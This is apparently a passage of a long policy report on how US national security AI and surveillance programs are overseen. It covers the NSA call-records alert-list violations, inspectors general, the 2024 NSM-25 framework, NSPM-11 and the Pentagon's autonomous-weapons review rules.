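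The court had also ordered the NSA's inspector general, its lawyers and the compliance staff of its signals intelligence branch to review the program. All three concentrated on how analysts searched the stored archive, where the NSA believed the rule applied. The inspector general came closest to finding the problem. In April 2006, before the program began, that office suggested describing the alert process in the court's order for clarity, but the signals intelligence staff did not do so. When the office studied the program's controls later that year, the signals intelligence branch indicated in writing that the numbers on the list had met the standard. The inspector general evidently accepted this, so the check relied on information from the people being checked. Monthly meetings between oversight and operational staff also ended in January 2008, when managers decided they were unnecessary.

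Alexander identified eleven NSA employees who knew, or may have known, before the briefing that the list included unapproved numbers. Five of them were on the distribution list for the reports that denied it, though he noted that this does not prove they had read the reports. He found no sign that anyone had deliberately misled the court, and the evidence fits that account. But even if no one meant to mislead the court, the NSA gave it false information for over two years while some of the agency's staff had the facts to correct it.

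The alert list was one of several violations. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard, because they did not realize they were using the restricted records. The NSA gave analysts more training and changed the software so that they had to switch on access deliberately. Two analysts then made 280 improper searches between December 2008 and January 2009. In February 2009, the NSA discovered that another of its automated tools had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006.

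### What the court ordered

The Justice Department asked the court to leave the program's authorization unchanged. The NSA had shut down the alert list on 24 January, after an attempted repair loaded the wrong list, and Alexander had ordered a full technical review. The department argued that nobody had willfully broken the court's orders and that the program's intelligence value was "unquestionable". It also pointed out that none of the 275 reports the NSA had sent to other agencies came from a search that began with an unapproved number. The NSA had kept the alerts within its counterterrorism staff. These facts limit the harm anyone can show, but the NSA had still checked Americans' calls against thousands of numbers every day in a way the court had forbidden.

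On 2 March 2009 Walton let the NSA keep collecting records but restricted its use of them. Analysts had to ask the court's permission for each search, except when they needed immediate access to prevent an imminent threat to life. In those cases the government had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Technical staff could still use the records to check their quality and build safeguards. Once the review was complete, the government had to report all further violations, swear that it had tested its repairs successfully and propose new procedures. Walton wrote that the NSA had violated the restrictions so often that this part of the program "has never functioned effectively".

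Walton also asked what the program had achieved. The government had cited three preliminary FBI investigations that began with tips from the program, but he did not find the opening of a preliminary investigation especially significant in itself. He required the FBI's director to explain the program's value under oath. But the government insisted that the collection was vital, so he thought it would be imprudent to stop it. A judge who depends on an agency to assess a threat has little basis for rejecting its assessment, even after losing confidence in the agency on other matters.

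On 30 April 2009 the NSA told the Justice Department that analysts were still searching and storing records in ways the court had forbidden, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a University of Michigan archive of court cases. Homan and Kincaid (2014) write in another of the archive's case summaries that in September, after the technical review, the NSA told the court about several more instances of mishandling.

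### The oversight board's findings in 2014

The public learned of the program in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders. The government later declassified many of the filings from 2009. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its review on 23 January 2014, according to its chairman's written testimony to the House Judiciary Committee (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). Senator Richard Blumenthal noted at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that the board had done the work with very few staff and under great time pressure.

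The board concluded that the program "lacks a viable legal foundation" in section 215, seriously threatened privacy and civil liberties, and had shown "only limited value", according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It recommended ending the program, though two of its five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, voted against that recommendation. Many judges of the surveillance court had approved the collection over the years, so there was real disagreement about whether it was legal.

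The board looked at more than the court had in 2009. Walton had mainly considered whether the NSA was following its restrictions, and he accepted earlier rulings that the law allowed the collection if it did. The board could also examine whether the program had a sound legal basis and how useful it was, and it could do so in public because of the leak. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

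### What inspectors general achieved

The NSA's inspector general missed the alert list, but other IGs have uncovered serious abuses in secret programs. Shirin Sinnar, a law professor at Stanford, studied five of their reviews from the years after September 2001. She published a short version as Sinnar (2012), in *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight*, and the full study a year later as *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013). She chose reviews that concerned individual rights:

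- the Justice Department IG's review of the detention of hundreds of Muslim immigrants after the 2001 attacks;
- the same office's review of how the FBI obtained phone and email records;
- the CIA IG's review of the agency's interrogations of suspected terrorists;
- the Department of Homeland Security IG's review of the transfer of Maher Arar, a Canadian citizen, to Syria;
- the Pentagon IG's review of the military's monitoring of protests inside the United States.

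The clearest success of oversight by an inspector general (IG) involved the FBI. In 2007 the Justice Department's IG revealed that the FBI had used "exigent letters" to get customers' records from phone companies on hundreds of occasions. In the letters, the FBI falsely claimed that it had already requested grand jury subpoenas and that there was an emergency. The customers didn't know about the letters, so they couldn't have sued. Use of the letters fell sharply once FBI staff heard that the IG was investigating, and the bureau banned them after the findings came out. IGs can read classified documents and question staff without facing the barriers that often stop lawsuits, and Sinnar argues that this may make IGs most valuable where secrecy is greatest.

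IGs can also criticize conduct that no court has ruled unlawful. When the Justice Department's IG reported on the immigrant detentions in 2003, a legal challenge to them was still before the courts. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, had judged the detentions lawful, but the IG faulted the government for profoundly harming innocent people. The report drew wide attention from the media and Congress and helped some of the former detainees win a settlement.

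In *Protecting Rights from Within?* Sinnar argues that an ideal system of oversight would make secret practices visible, identify wrongdoing, give relief to victims, hold officials accountable and change the rules to prevent further abuse. She finds that the best reviews did well on the first two. They also led agencies to tighten their procedures and sometimes to hold junior and mid-level staff to account. But they brought little relief for most victims, no consequences for senior officials and few lasting limits on what agencies could do. After banning exigent letters, the FBI claimed a new legal basis for asking phone companies for records, and by 2012 Congress had not acted on the IG's request to control its use.

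The CIA case shows how an agency can resist oversight. In 2004 its inspector general (IG) reported that interrogators had exceeded even the permissive legal advice they were given, and had waterboarded one detainee 183 times. The report apparently contributed to the Office of Legal Counsel's decision to withdraw its support for coercive interrogation, but the office later restored that support under new leadership. In 2007 the CIA opened an investigation into the IG's office, which afterwards accepted a "quality control" officer and an ombudsman to hear complaints against the IG. The public saw none of the 2004 report until President Obama took office.

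Sinnar also notes that the five IGs avoided questions of constitutional rights and assessed conduct against statutes, regulations, agency guidelines or general standards of propriety. IGs can only recommend changes and rely on agencies and Congress to act, and politicians may have little reason to do so when the people harmed are foreigners or members of an unpopular minority. She does not conclude that IGs should be able to enforce their recommendations, because lacking that power probably leaves them freer to write strong criticism. In a later article, *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015), she warns of "mission drift", in which an internal office set up to protect rights gradually turns to protecting security.

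Sinnar's sample of five IG reviews is small, and she found that the reviews varied a good deal in independence and rigor. She studied only reviews that IGs carried out, so her work can show what an IG can find but not how many abuses IGs never looked for.

### What the cases share and where they differ

In both main cases, insiders interpreted a rule as not covering the part of the system that was going wrong. People in the Pentagon thought cybersecurity policy was about networks and office computers, and NSA staff thought the court's standard applied only to archived records. The earlier disputes over the exemption were about how agencies interpreted its boundary, and in these cases agencies had the same freedom to interpret their separate rules. The phrase "principal basis" in M-25-21 gives agencies similar freedom.

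Officials also took paperwork as proof that their systems worked as they should. Weapons offices relied on their lists of security controls, and the NSA had written procedures, training and regular reports to a court. The problems came to light when people examined what the systems did. Testers broke into the weapons, and government lawyers asked an NSA employee to explain the alert list. Experts told GAO that weapons programs generally had not understood the many ways information flowed in and out of their systems, and nobody at the NSA understood its whole system for handling call records.

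The Pentagon had a stronger incentive to fix its problem than the NSA did, because a weapon that an enemy can take over endangers the military itself. The people whose calls the NSA checked did not know about it and could not complain. Yet the Pentagon did not begin fixing the problem in earnest until about 2014. In one respect, this makes the weapons case more discouraging, since self-interest should have made separate rules work there if it could anywhere.

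The overseers also had unequal powers. GAO could publish its findings after a Pentagon security review and brief Congress on the classified details, but it could not order repairs. The surveillance court could stop the NSA from using its records, and did so within seven weeks of learning what the agency was doing. But the court relied on others to tell it, and it had already approved the program for more than two years on the basis of a false description.

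Two public cases cannot show how often separate rules fail, because failures attract leaks, hearings and declassification, while an exempt program that follows its rules may never become public. GAO's evidence is broader, since testers found serious weaknesses in nearly all the major weapons they examined, but it concerns one kind of system and mostly reflects policies from before the 2014 changes. Ordinary rules do not guarantee success either. GAO's report on weapons describes the 2014 attack on the Office of Personnel Management, a civilian agency whose personnel systems came under the ordinary security rules. The intruders were in its networks for at least 14 months and took the personnel files of 4.2 million government employees and background information from security clearance checks on 21 million people.

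## Which AI rules cover national security systems across the government?

In the weapons and phone-records cases, the agency that ran the system also decided what its rules meant. President Biden tried to set common rules for AI in national security systems across all agencies. On 24 October 2024 he signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, contained most of the detail. President Trump rescinded both on 5 June 2026 and gave officials 90 days to write a replacement. Six months later, no replacement appears to be public.

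### What the 2024 framework prohibited

The framework covered AI used as a component of a national security system, which OMB's memorandum had exempted. The White House used OMB's six-part definition of such systems, so all federal AI fell under one document or the other. The framework applied to existing tools as well as new ones, but not to most research or to trials of products that an agency was only considering buying. AI in autonomous weapons stayed under the Pentagon's own directive.

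Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised protected rights such as free speech and assembly;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion, disability or another listed trait;
- infer people's emotions from data about them, unless there was a lawful and justified reason, such as the health of consenting government staff;
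- infer traits such as religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before an attack, unless the AI had undergone rigorous testing and trained staff oversaw the estimates;
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status or entry to the United States;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers of that;
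- remove human beings from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Some of these bans were weaker than they look. Two forbade only conduct that was already unlawful. An agency that tracked a protester for both her speeches and her travel could have argued that it was not acting "solely" on protected activity. The rules on nuclear weapons, immigration and casualty estimates were stronger, because an auditor could check whether a person had made the decision or whether anyone had tested the tool.

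### High-impact uses and the safeguards for them

The framework kept OMB's "principal basis" test for high-impact AI but listed more risks, including those to national security, international norms and democratic values.

The White House presumed that AI was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced certain activities. These included identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, labeling someone a suspected terrorist or insider threat, and determining immigration status. They also included work with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, the use of malicious software that could spread or rewrite its own code without human oversight, and the production of finished intelligence analysis solely by AI. The activities on OMB's list also counted, but only if they took place in the United States, affected "U.S. persons" (a legal term that covers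 citizens and permanent residents) or related to immigration.

Because of this last limit, using Maven to pick out vehicles or buildings abroad as targets would have matched nothing on the presumed list. It could still have met the general definition, since an attack endangers people's safety, but the Pentagon would have made that judgment itself. The border case from the first section was clearer, because the framework presumed that AI influencing entry to the country was high-impact, even inside a classified system.

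Agencies had to follow twelve minimum practices for high-impact AI, starting with a written assessment of the tool's purpose, expected benefits, possible failures and data. If an agency could not see the data behind a commercial model, it had to get a sufficient description from the supplier. Agencies also had to test each tool in a realistic context. The framework advised against using any tool that failed this test, or whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its remaining risks.

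Agencies also had to train operators on the tool's limits, guard against excessive trust in its output, make someone clearly accountable for decisions and give staff a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. They had to check for harmful bias, including, where relevant, whether the tool performed worse for some demographic groups, and monitor the tool in use.

Government employees, service members and people with job offers had further protection when AI was a "significant" basis for a decision about them, a lower threshold than "principal". Agencies had to tell them if AI had informed an adverse decision, such as the loss of access to classified information, and offer an appeal to a human where practicable. Travelers at the border had no right to notice or appeal. For them, the framework only suggested that oversight officials make sure their agency had adequate procedures for complaints.

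### Waivers, officers and reporting

Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, who could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular tool. The officer had to consult the agency's privacy and civil liberties officials or other relevant staff, and put the reasons in writing. The officer also had to find that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or cause "exceptionally grave damage to national security", which is also the test for classifying information as top secret. Waivers lasted up to a year and were renewable. The officer could not delegate the power, and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days.

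The framework gave the chief AI officer conflicting jobs. The officer was to remove barriers to AI use, oversee compliance, decide on waivers, and chair the agency's AI governance board or pick its chair. The framework also required an independent evaluation of each high-impact tool "to the extent practicable", by someone not directly involved in developing it, and named the officer as a possible reviewer. An officer under pressure to get a tool into use could therefore have both evaluated it and waived a safeguard for it.

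Every year agencies had to send the national security adviser an inventory of their high-impact uses, including those with waivers. The public was to get less:

- the yearly number of waivers, and how many were active, from the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other departments as appropriate;
- any categories of prohibited or high-impact AI that a department added to the White House's lists, except for classified ones;
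- a yearly report from each agency's privacy or oversight officials, as far as secrecy allowed.

As with the Pentagon's waivers under M-25-21, these totals would not have shown which tools an agency never treated as high-impact.

### How much took effect

Agencies had 60 days, until 23 December 2024, to appoint chief AI officers and set up governance boards. The practices for high-impact AI were not binding until 22 April 2025, when departments' own guidance on AI in national security systems was also due. New data policies were due by 21 July 2025. Biden left office in January 2025, so the later requirements fell to an administration that opposed his approach. Soon after taking office, Trump ordered senior officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

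NSM-25 still remained in force, and the practices bound agencies for a little over thirteen months. It is unclear how many agencies followed them. Officials seem to have still been working out the rules in March 2026. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* reported that month that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was developing a policy framework and standards to speed the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools. The Information Security Oversight Office also told agencies in a March notice that AI was often advancing faster than the government could write guidance and risk policies for it (ISOO 2026).

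The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It gives no example of a tool that the framework delayed, so it is little help in judging how strictly agencies applied the rules or how much the rules slowed adoption.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

NSPM-11 covers the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence community, and any other agency that uses national security systems or "otherwise" has a national security role. Its scope is wider than the framework's because it covers whole institutions. An ordinary AI payroll assistant at the Pentagon now falls under NSPM-11's general policies as well as OMB's M-25-21.

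Trump's memorandum sets out four policies, or "pillars". Under *adoption*, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Under *adaptation*, they should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customize or build their own where security or the mission requires it. The other two, *assurance* and *accountability*, contain the safeguards that remain.

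The assurance pillar requires all the AI that these agencies adopt, such as a tool that translates intercepted messages, to have four properties that the memorandum defines.

- **Reliable** means that it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. The tool translates the languages and kinds of message it is meant for to the required accuracy.
- **Robust** means that it maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use. Slang or a poor recording should not make its output useless.
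- **Steerable** means that people can shape its internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives. The agency can make it flag doubtful passages and not guess at them.
- **Controllable** means that people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action. If the translations get worse, staff can notice and withdraw the tool.

These requirements apply to all AI, whereas the framework's practices were mandatory only for high-impact uses and those affecting staff. But NSPM-11 does not set a passing score, name a reviewer or specify what agencies should do if a tool fails. It also leaves out the framework's practices of comparing risks with benefits and checking for unequal performance across groups. A face-matching tool could count as reliable by meeting its required overall accuracy, even if it made most of its errors on one ethnic group.

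### Vendors and the chain of command

Agencies must also make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary is able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement matters for commercial AI because a supplier that hosts a model on its own servers can usually alter it or cut off access.

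The rule helps with assurance, because test results may not apply to a model that the supplier has since changed. It also removes a check on misuse, because a company that believed an agency was misusing its model could object but could not switch it off. The background is evidently the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models.

NSPM-11 requires the defense secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the four pillars, even where the company is only a subcontractor. They may make exceptions of up to a year, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. These exceptions for suppliers are the only waivers in NSPM-11, whereas waivers under the 2024 framework excused agencies from safeguards.

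Under the accountability pillar, agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for making sure their staff follow these limits, the Constitution and privacy law.

Making commanders responsible gives investigators someone to hold to account and suits an organization that already operates by giving and following orders. It helps less in discovering that something has gone wrong. The NSA's director was responsible for the alert list, for example, yet nobody at the agency fully understood it. The framework at least required staff to produce assessments and test results that a superior could read.

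### What the rescission removed

NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework is clearly part of that guidance, since NSM-25 ordered it. It is less clear whether the phrase also cancels the guidance that departments wrote for their own staff under NSM-25. Trump ordered agencies to update "all relevant policies" after the new government-wide policy comes out, which implies that some of their existing policies remain in force until then. Older documents, such as the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy and the intelligence community's ethics framework, do not depend on NSM-25, so the rescission probably did not affect them.

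The framework lapsed on 5 June and its replacement was not due until 3 September, which left a gap even if everyone met their deadlines. The Pentagon had announced its deals for commercial AI on classified networks only in May, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### The deadlines and what became of them

| Due in 2026 | Task | Responsible officials |
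|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Policy on governing AI in national security systems | CNSS and OMB |
| 3 September | Classified annex to NSPM-11 | Not named |
| 3 September | Update to the directive on autonomous weapons | Defense secretary |
| 3 September | Plan for computing resources, including a range for testing AI | President's science adviser and OMB |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing national security AI | Defense secretary, through the NSA's director, and Director of National Intelligence |
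| 3 October | Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Director of National Intelligence, defense secretary and NSA's director |
| 3 October | Faster purchasing from several AI suppliers | Defense secretary and heads of agencies with intelligence elements |
| 3 October | Security partnerships with AI companies | Defense secretary, energy secretary, Director of National Intelligence and NSA's director |
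| 3 October | Shared exchanges of data and models | The same four officials |
| 3 October | Training curriculum on AI for national security | Director of National Intelligence and defense secretary |
| 3 October | First steps toward a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the government's personnel office |

The policy from the CNSS and OMB matters most because it is the direct replacement for the framework. Trump told them to make it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for ordinary systems, including M-25-21, and to include reporting requirements. If they followed that instruction closely, the policy would restore impact assessments, testing before use and perhaps an inventory. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. They may have issued it privately, since NSPM-11 does not require publication.

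The committee was also being reorganized under NSPM-12, which Trump signed a week after giving it this task. It specializes in protecting computers from attack, but it has to write rules on the lawful and accurate use of AI, and none of its four voting members represents a privacy or civil liberties office.

Outsiders have little chance of checking the other safeguards on the list. The annex is classified. The testing methods go to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director for review and will be published only "where appropriate". The risk strategy must also go through review before publication, and NSPM-11 sets no date for publishing it. The absence of a public document is therefore weak evidence that the government missed a deadline.

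In October, NSA (2026) and other agencies, including NIST's center for AI standards, published related advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents. The advice is useful for handling failures, but it does not provide a standard method for testing a system before use. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term. The term may be left over from an earlier draft, or the classified annex may use it.

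### The three documents compared

National security systems are exempt from M-25-21. The table compares its rules with those of the framework that applied to these systems until June 2026 and the memorandum that applies now.

| | M-25-21 (ordinary systems) | NSM-25 and its framework (October 2024 to June 2026) | NSPM-11 (since June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | No list of banned uses, but agencies must stop high-impact uses that do not comply | Nine banned uses | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
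| Testing before use | Required for high-impact AI | Required for high-impact AI, in a realistic context | Required in general terms for all AI, with the methods left to later documents |
| Waivers of safeguards | Chief AI officer, in writing | Chief AI officer, in writing, for up to a year at a time | No process |
| Inventory | All uses, yearly; Pentagon and intelligence agencies exempt | High-impact uses, yearly | None yet |
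| Public reporting | Inventory and summaries of waivers, with exceptions for some agencies | Number of waivers, added categories and oversight reports, as far as secrecy allowed | None yet |
| Outside review | OMB receives inventories and waivers | National security adviser received inventories and waivers | White House officials review testing methods and the risk strategy, not individual uses |

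The 2024 framework was closer to M-25-21 than to NSPM-11 on nearly every row, and its prohibitions were stricter than those in either. But none of the three documents requires anyone outside an agency to approve a high-impact tool before use, or gives members of the public a right they can enforce in court.

### How experts read the change

Four days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, which contains assessments by two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, considers the memo a sensible way to manage the government's dependence on AI companies. The government did not build the leading models and cannot easily do without them, so it uses its buying power. It offers companies valuable contracts and help with security, requires them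 to give up control over systems in the field, and brings in competing suppliers to avoid depending on any one company. Contracts include assurance requirements, and agencies develop their own tests of whether products meet them.

Nguyen contrasts this with Biden's reliance on voluntary testing of the most advanced models through NIST, a civilian body. He leaves out the framework, which already made agencies test their own high-impact AI. He also expects independent evaluation, but NSPM-11 does not require any, and the test range depends on funding from Congress. The larger problem is that a contract binds the supplier. It can guarantee that a face-matching tool is accurate and that nobody will switch it off, but not that the agency has a good reason to scan a particular crowd. Nguyen thinks Congress should set limits on such uses and write the assurance and accountability measures into law.

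Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, finds "more continuity than change". Both presidents' memoranda keep people responsible for military AI, and he regards an update to the autonomous weapons directive as common sense. But he doubts whether this White House will carry out a policy based on accountability and the rule of law, when it has spent eighteen months acting as if executive power had no limits. Horowitz is right about the principles, but there is much less continuity in the lists, assessments and reports that would have let someone check whether officials were following those principles.

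The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, concentrates on those procedures. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objects that Trump discarded the framework's prohibitions, high-impact categories and minimum practices without creating a new framework to replace them. It also criticizes NSPM-11 for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the Constitution and privacy laws protect many noncitizens too. The memorandum cannot repeal those laws, and Trump ordered agencies to apply it consistently with them, but staff who rely on the memorandum alone could misunderstand whom they must protect.

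EPIC's 9 June criticism did not mention that Trump had ordered a replacement policy modeled partly on M-25-21. It was then too early to conclude that the safeguards were gone for good. The criticism has become stronger since September, because the deadline has passed with no sign of a public policy. How much protection the rescission removed in practice depends on how far agencies had applied the framework, which is unclear.

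Other readers were more favorable. Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the orders to update military AI policies and recruit technical talent. Klare sees NSPM-11 and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn toward a "more cautious, custodial stance" after the administration had largely left AI companies alone. That description fits the new controls on suppliers better than the rules for agencies, which must now move faster with fewer specific safeguards.

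### The October 2026 task force

On 4 October 2026, a day after the second set of deadlines, Trump announced a task force on AI and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. He called it the "Super Intelligence Force" as part of his effort to rename AI "super intelligence". According to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, the task force includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the personnel office, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The NSA's AI Security Center has already adopted the new term, so the missing policy on national security systems may also appear under that name.

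The task force is mainly concerned with the companies that build advanced AI. It is meant to carry out a voluntary accord with six developers, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models. The task force has 120 days to finish its work, which would end in mid-February 2027 if the period began with that meeting.

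"Control and accountability" could extend to the government's own models, but the announced agenda does not mention AI in national security systems. Clayton would also be an awkward choice to examine it, because as Director of National Intelligence he coordinates the agencies that run many of these systems. He also shares responsibility for the risk strategy and testing methods that were due the day before his appointment.

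## How does the Pentagon check its own AI?

There is still no government-wide policy on AI in national security systems, so the Pentagon's own rules mostly govern military AI. All of the Pentagon's AI must follow a set of ethical principles. Lawyers review weapons, security officials authorize computer systems, and testers try out new equipment before troops rely on it. A weapon that selects its own targets may also need approval from senior officials under Directive 3000.09. Pentagon staff run all of these checks and publish little about the results.

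### The 2020 principles and what became of them

In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is the latest public version of Directive 3000.09, lists them:

- *Responsible*: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- *Equitable*: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
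- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data, design and methods.
- *Reliable*: each AI system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests it within those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable*: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

The principle on bias has mattered more since the 2024 framework's rule on bias checks lapsed in June 2026. It is now probably the main public rule on bias in military AI.

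The Pentagon then tried to turn the principles into procedures, under the name "Responsible AI". GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the effort. In May 2021 the deputy secretary set six priority areas, and a 2022 plan divided them into 64 tasks, such as developing tools to apply the principles at each stage of a system's life. The military services and defense agencies had to carry out and staff many of the tasks. One of their first steps was to name officials to lead the work. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026).

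One of the plan's aims from the start was to speed up adoption, since its drafters argued that staff hesitate to use AI they don't trust. But the principles do not specify who must approve a tool or what score it must reach. The 2023 directive still instructed officials to "formulate concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice. Without such requirements, a program manager can declare a tool traceable and an auditor has little basis to disagree.

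### The office in charge

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced an earlier AI center in 2022, leads both the adoption of AI and the oversight of responsible AI. Its Responsible AI Division has a similar dual role. Officials told GAO that the division was to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring while also streamlining policy barriers. Another branch runs "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare particular uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems. In February 2026 the office's staff put the number of AI uses across the department at 378, but there is no public list of them.

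The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) originally reported to the deputy defense secretary. The 2021 memorandum that set it up was meant to create an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that the move could bury its work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, replied in Federal News Network's *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026) that the change let the office work much more quickly.

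Mapes's answer is about delivering AI, but the move looks worse for oversight. The under secretary who now supervises CDAO also oversees developmental testing and helps approve autonomous weapons for development. CDAO is supposed to evaluate the AI in those weapons and advise the defense secretary on it, so it would now have to criticize its own boss's decisions.

### Legal review, security and testing

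The Pentagon requires a legal review of any weapon that it plans to buy or build. Lawyers check whether the weapon complies with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war, which forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that troops cannot aim at a military target. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, the lawyers complete a preliminary review before development and a full one before troops use the weapon in operations. A modification also requires a review. Software changes much more often than the design of an artillery shell, so how often lawyers review an AI weapon depends largely on which updates officials treat as modifications.

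Security authorization applies to ordinary software as well as weapons. Before a system goes onto a Pentagon network, a designated official must examine its security and accept the remaining risk in writing. This review covers protection against intruders but not the system's accuracy. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 also requires protection against tampering and repeated tests against cyberattack.

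Testing comes in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets its specifications while they can still change the design. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. The directive requires both for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, even when the Pentagon buys them through a faster purchasing route. Testers must look for unanticipated behavior and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. After a software update, they must check that critical safety features still work.

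DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, sets testing standards, but it approves test plans only for major programs and others it selects. For smaller programs, the service that wants the weapon runs the tests and judges the results. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff sharply in 2025.

The directive does not set a maximum error rate for weapons. It requires program offices to minimize failures, which the Department of Defense defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. A single limit could not suit both an anti-missile gun and an armed drone over a city. But under this definition, the people who want the weapon decide what level is acceptable.

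### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The main rule in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper in which "appropriate" is a flexible term, whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within one weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it by hand.

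Many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe the rule is stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't contain that phrase, and it permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, tried to correct the same mistake before the 2023 revision.

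The flexibility makes sense because a ship facing a dozen missiles cannot wait for a sailor to approve each shot, while a rule loose enough for that ship would be much too loose for a drone hunting people. But it also makes it hard to prove that a level of judgment was inappropriate. More specific requirements, which testers can check, partly make up for this. An operator must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.

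### Which weapons need senior review

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator selects their targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets itself once someone activates it, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A missile that an officer sends against a particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous, however much software guides it. If the officer sends it to search an area for any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

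Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For the fielding decision, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Before development, the officials examine the design, the risk to people and things that are not targets, the test plans and the preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence that the weapon performed well in realistic tests, that operators have adequate training, and that someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures. A weapon needs a new review if later changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside the earlier approval.

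Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review, though the directive's other rules still cover them:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
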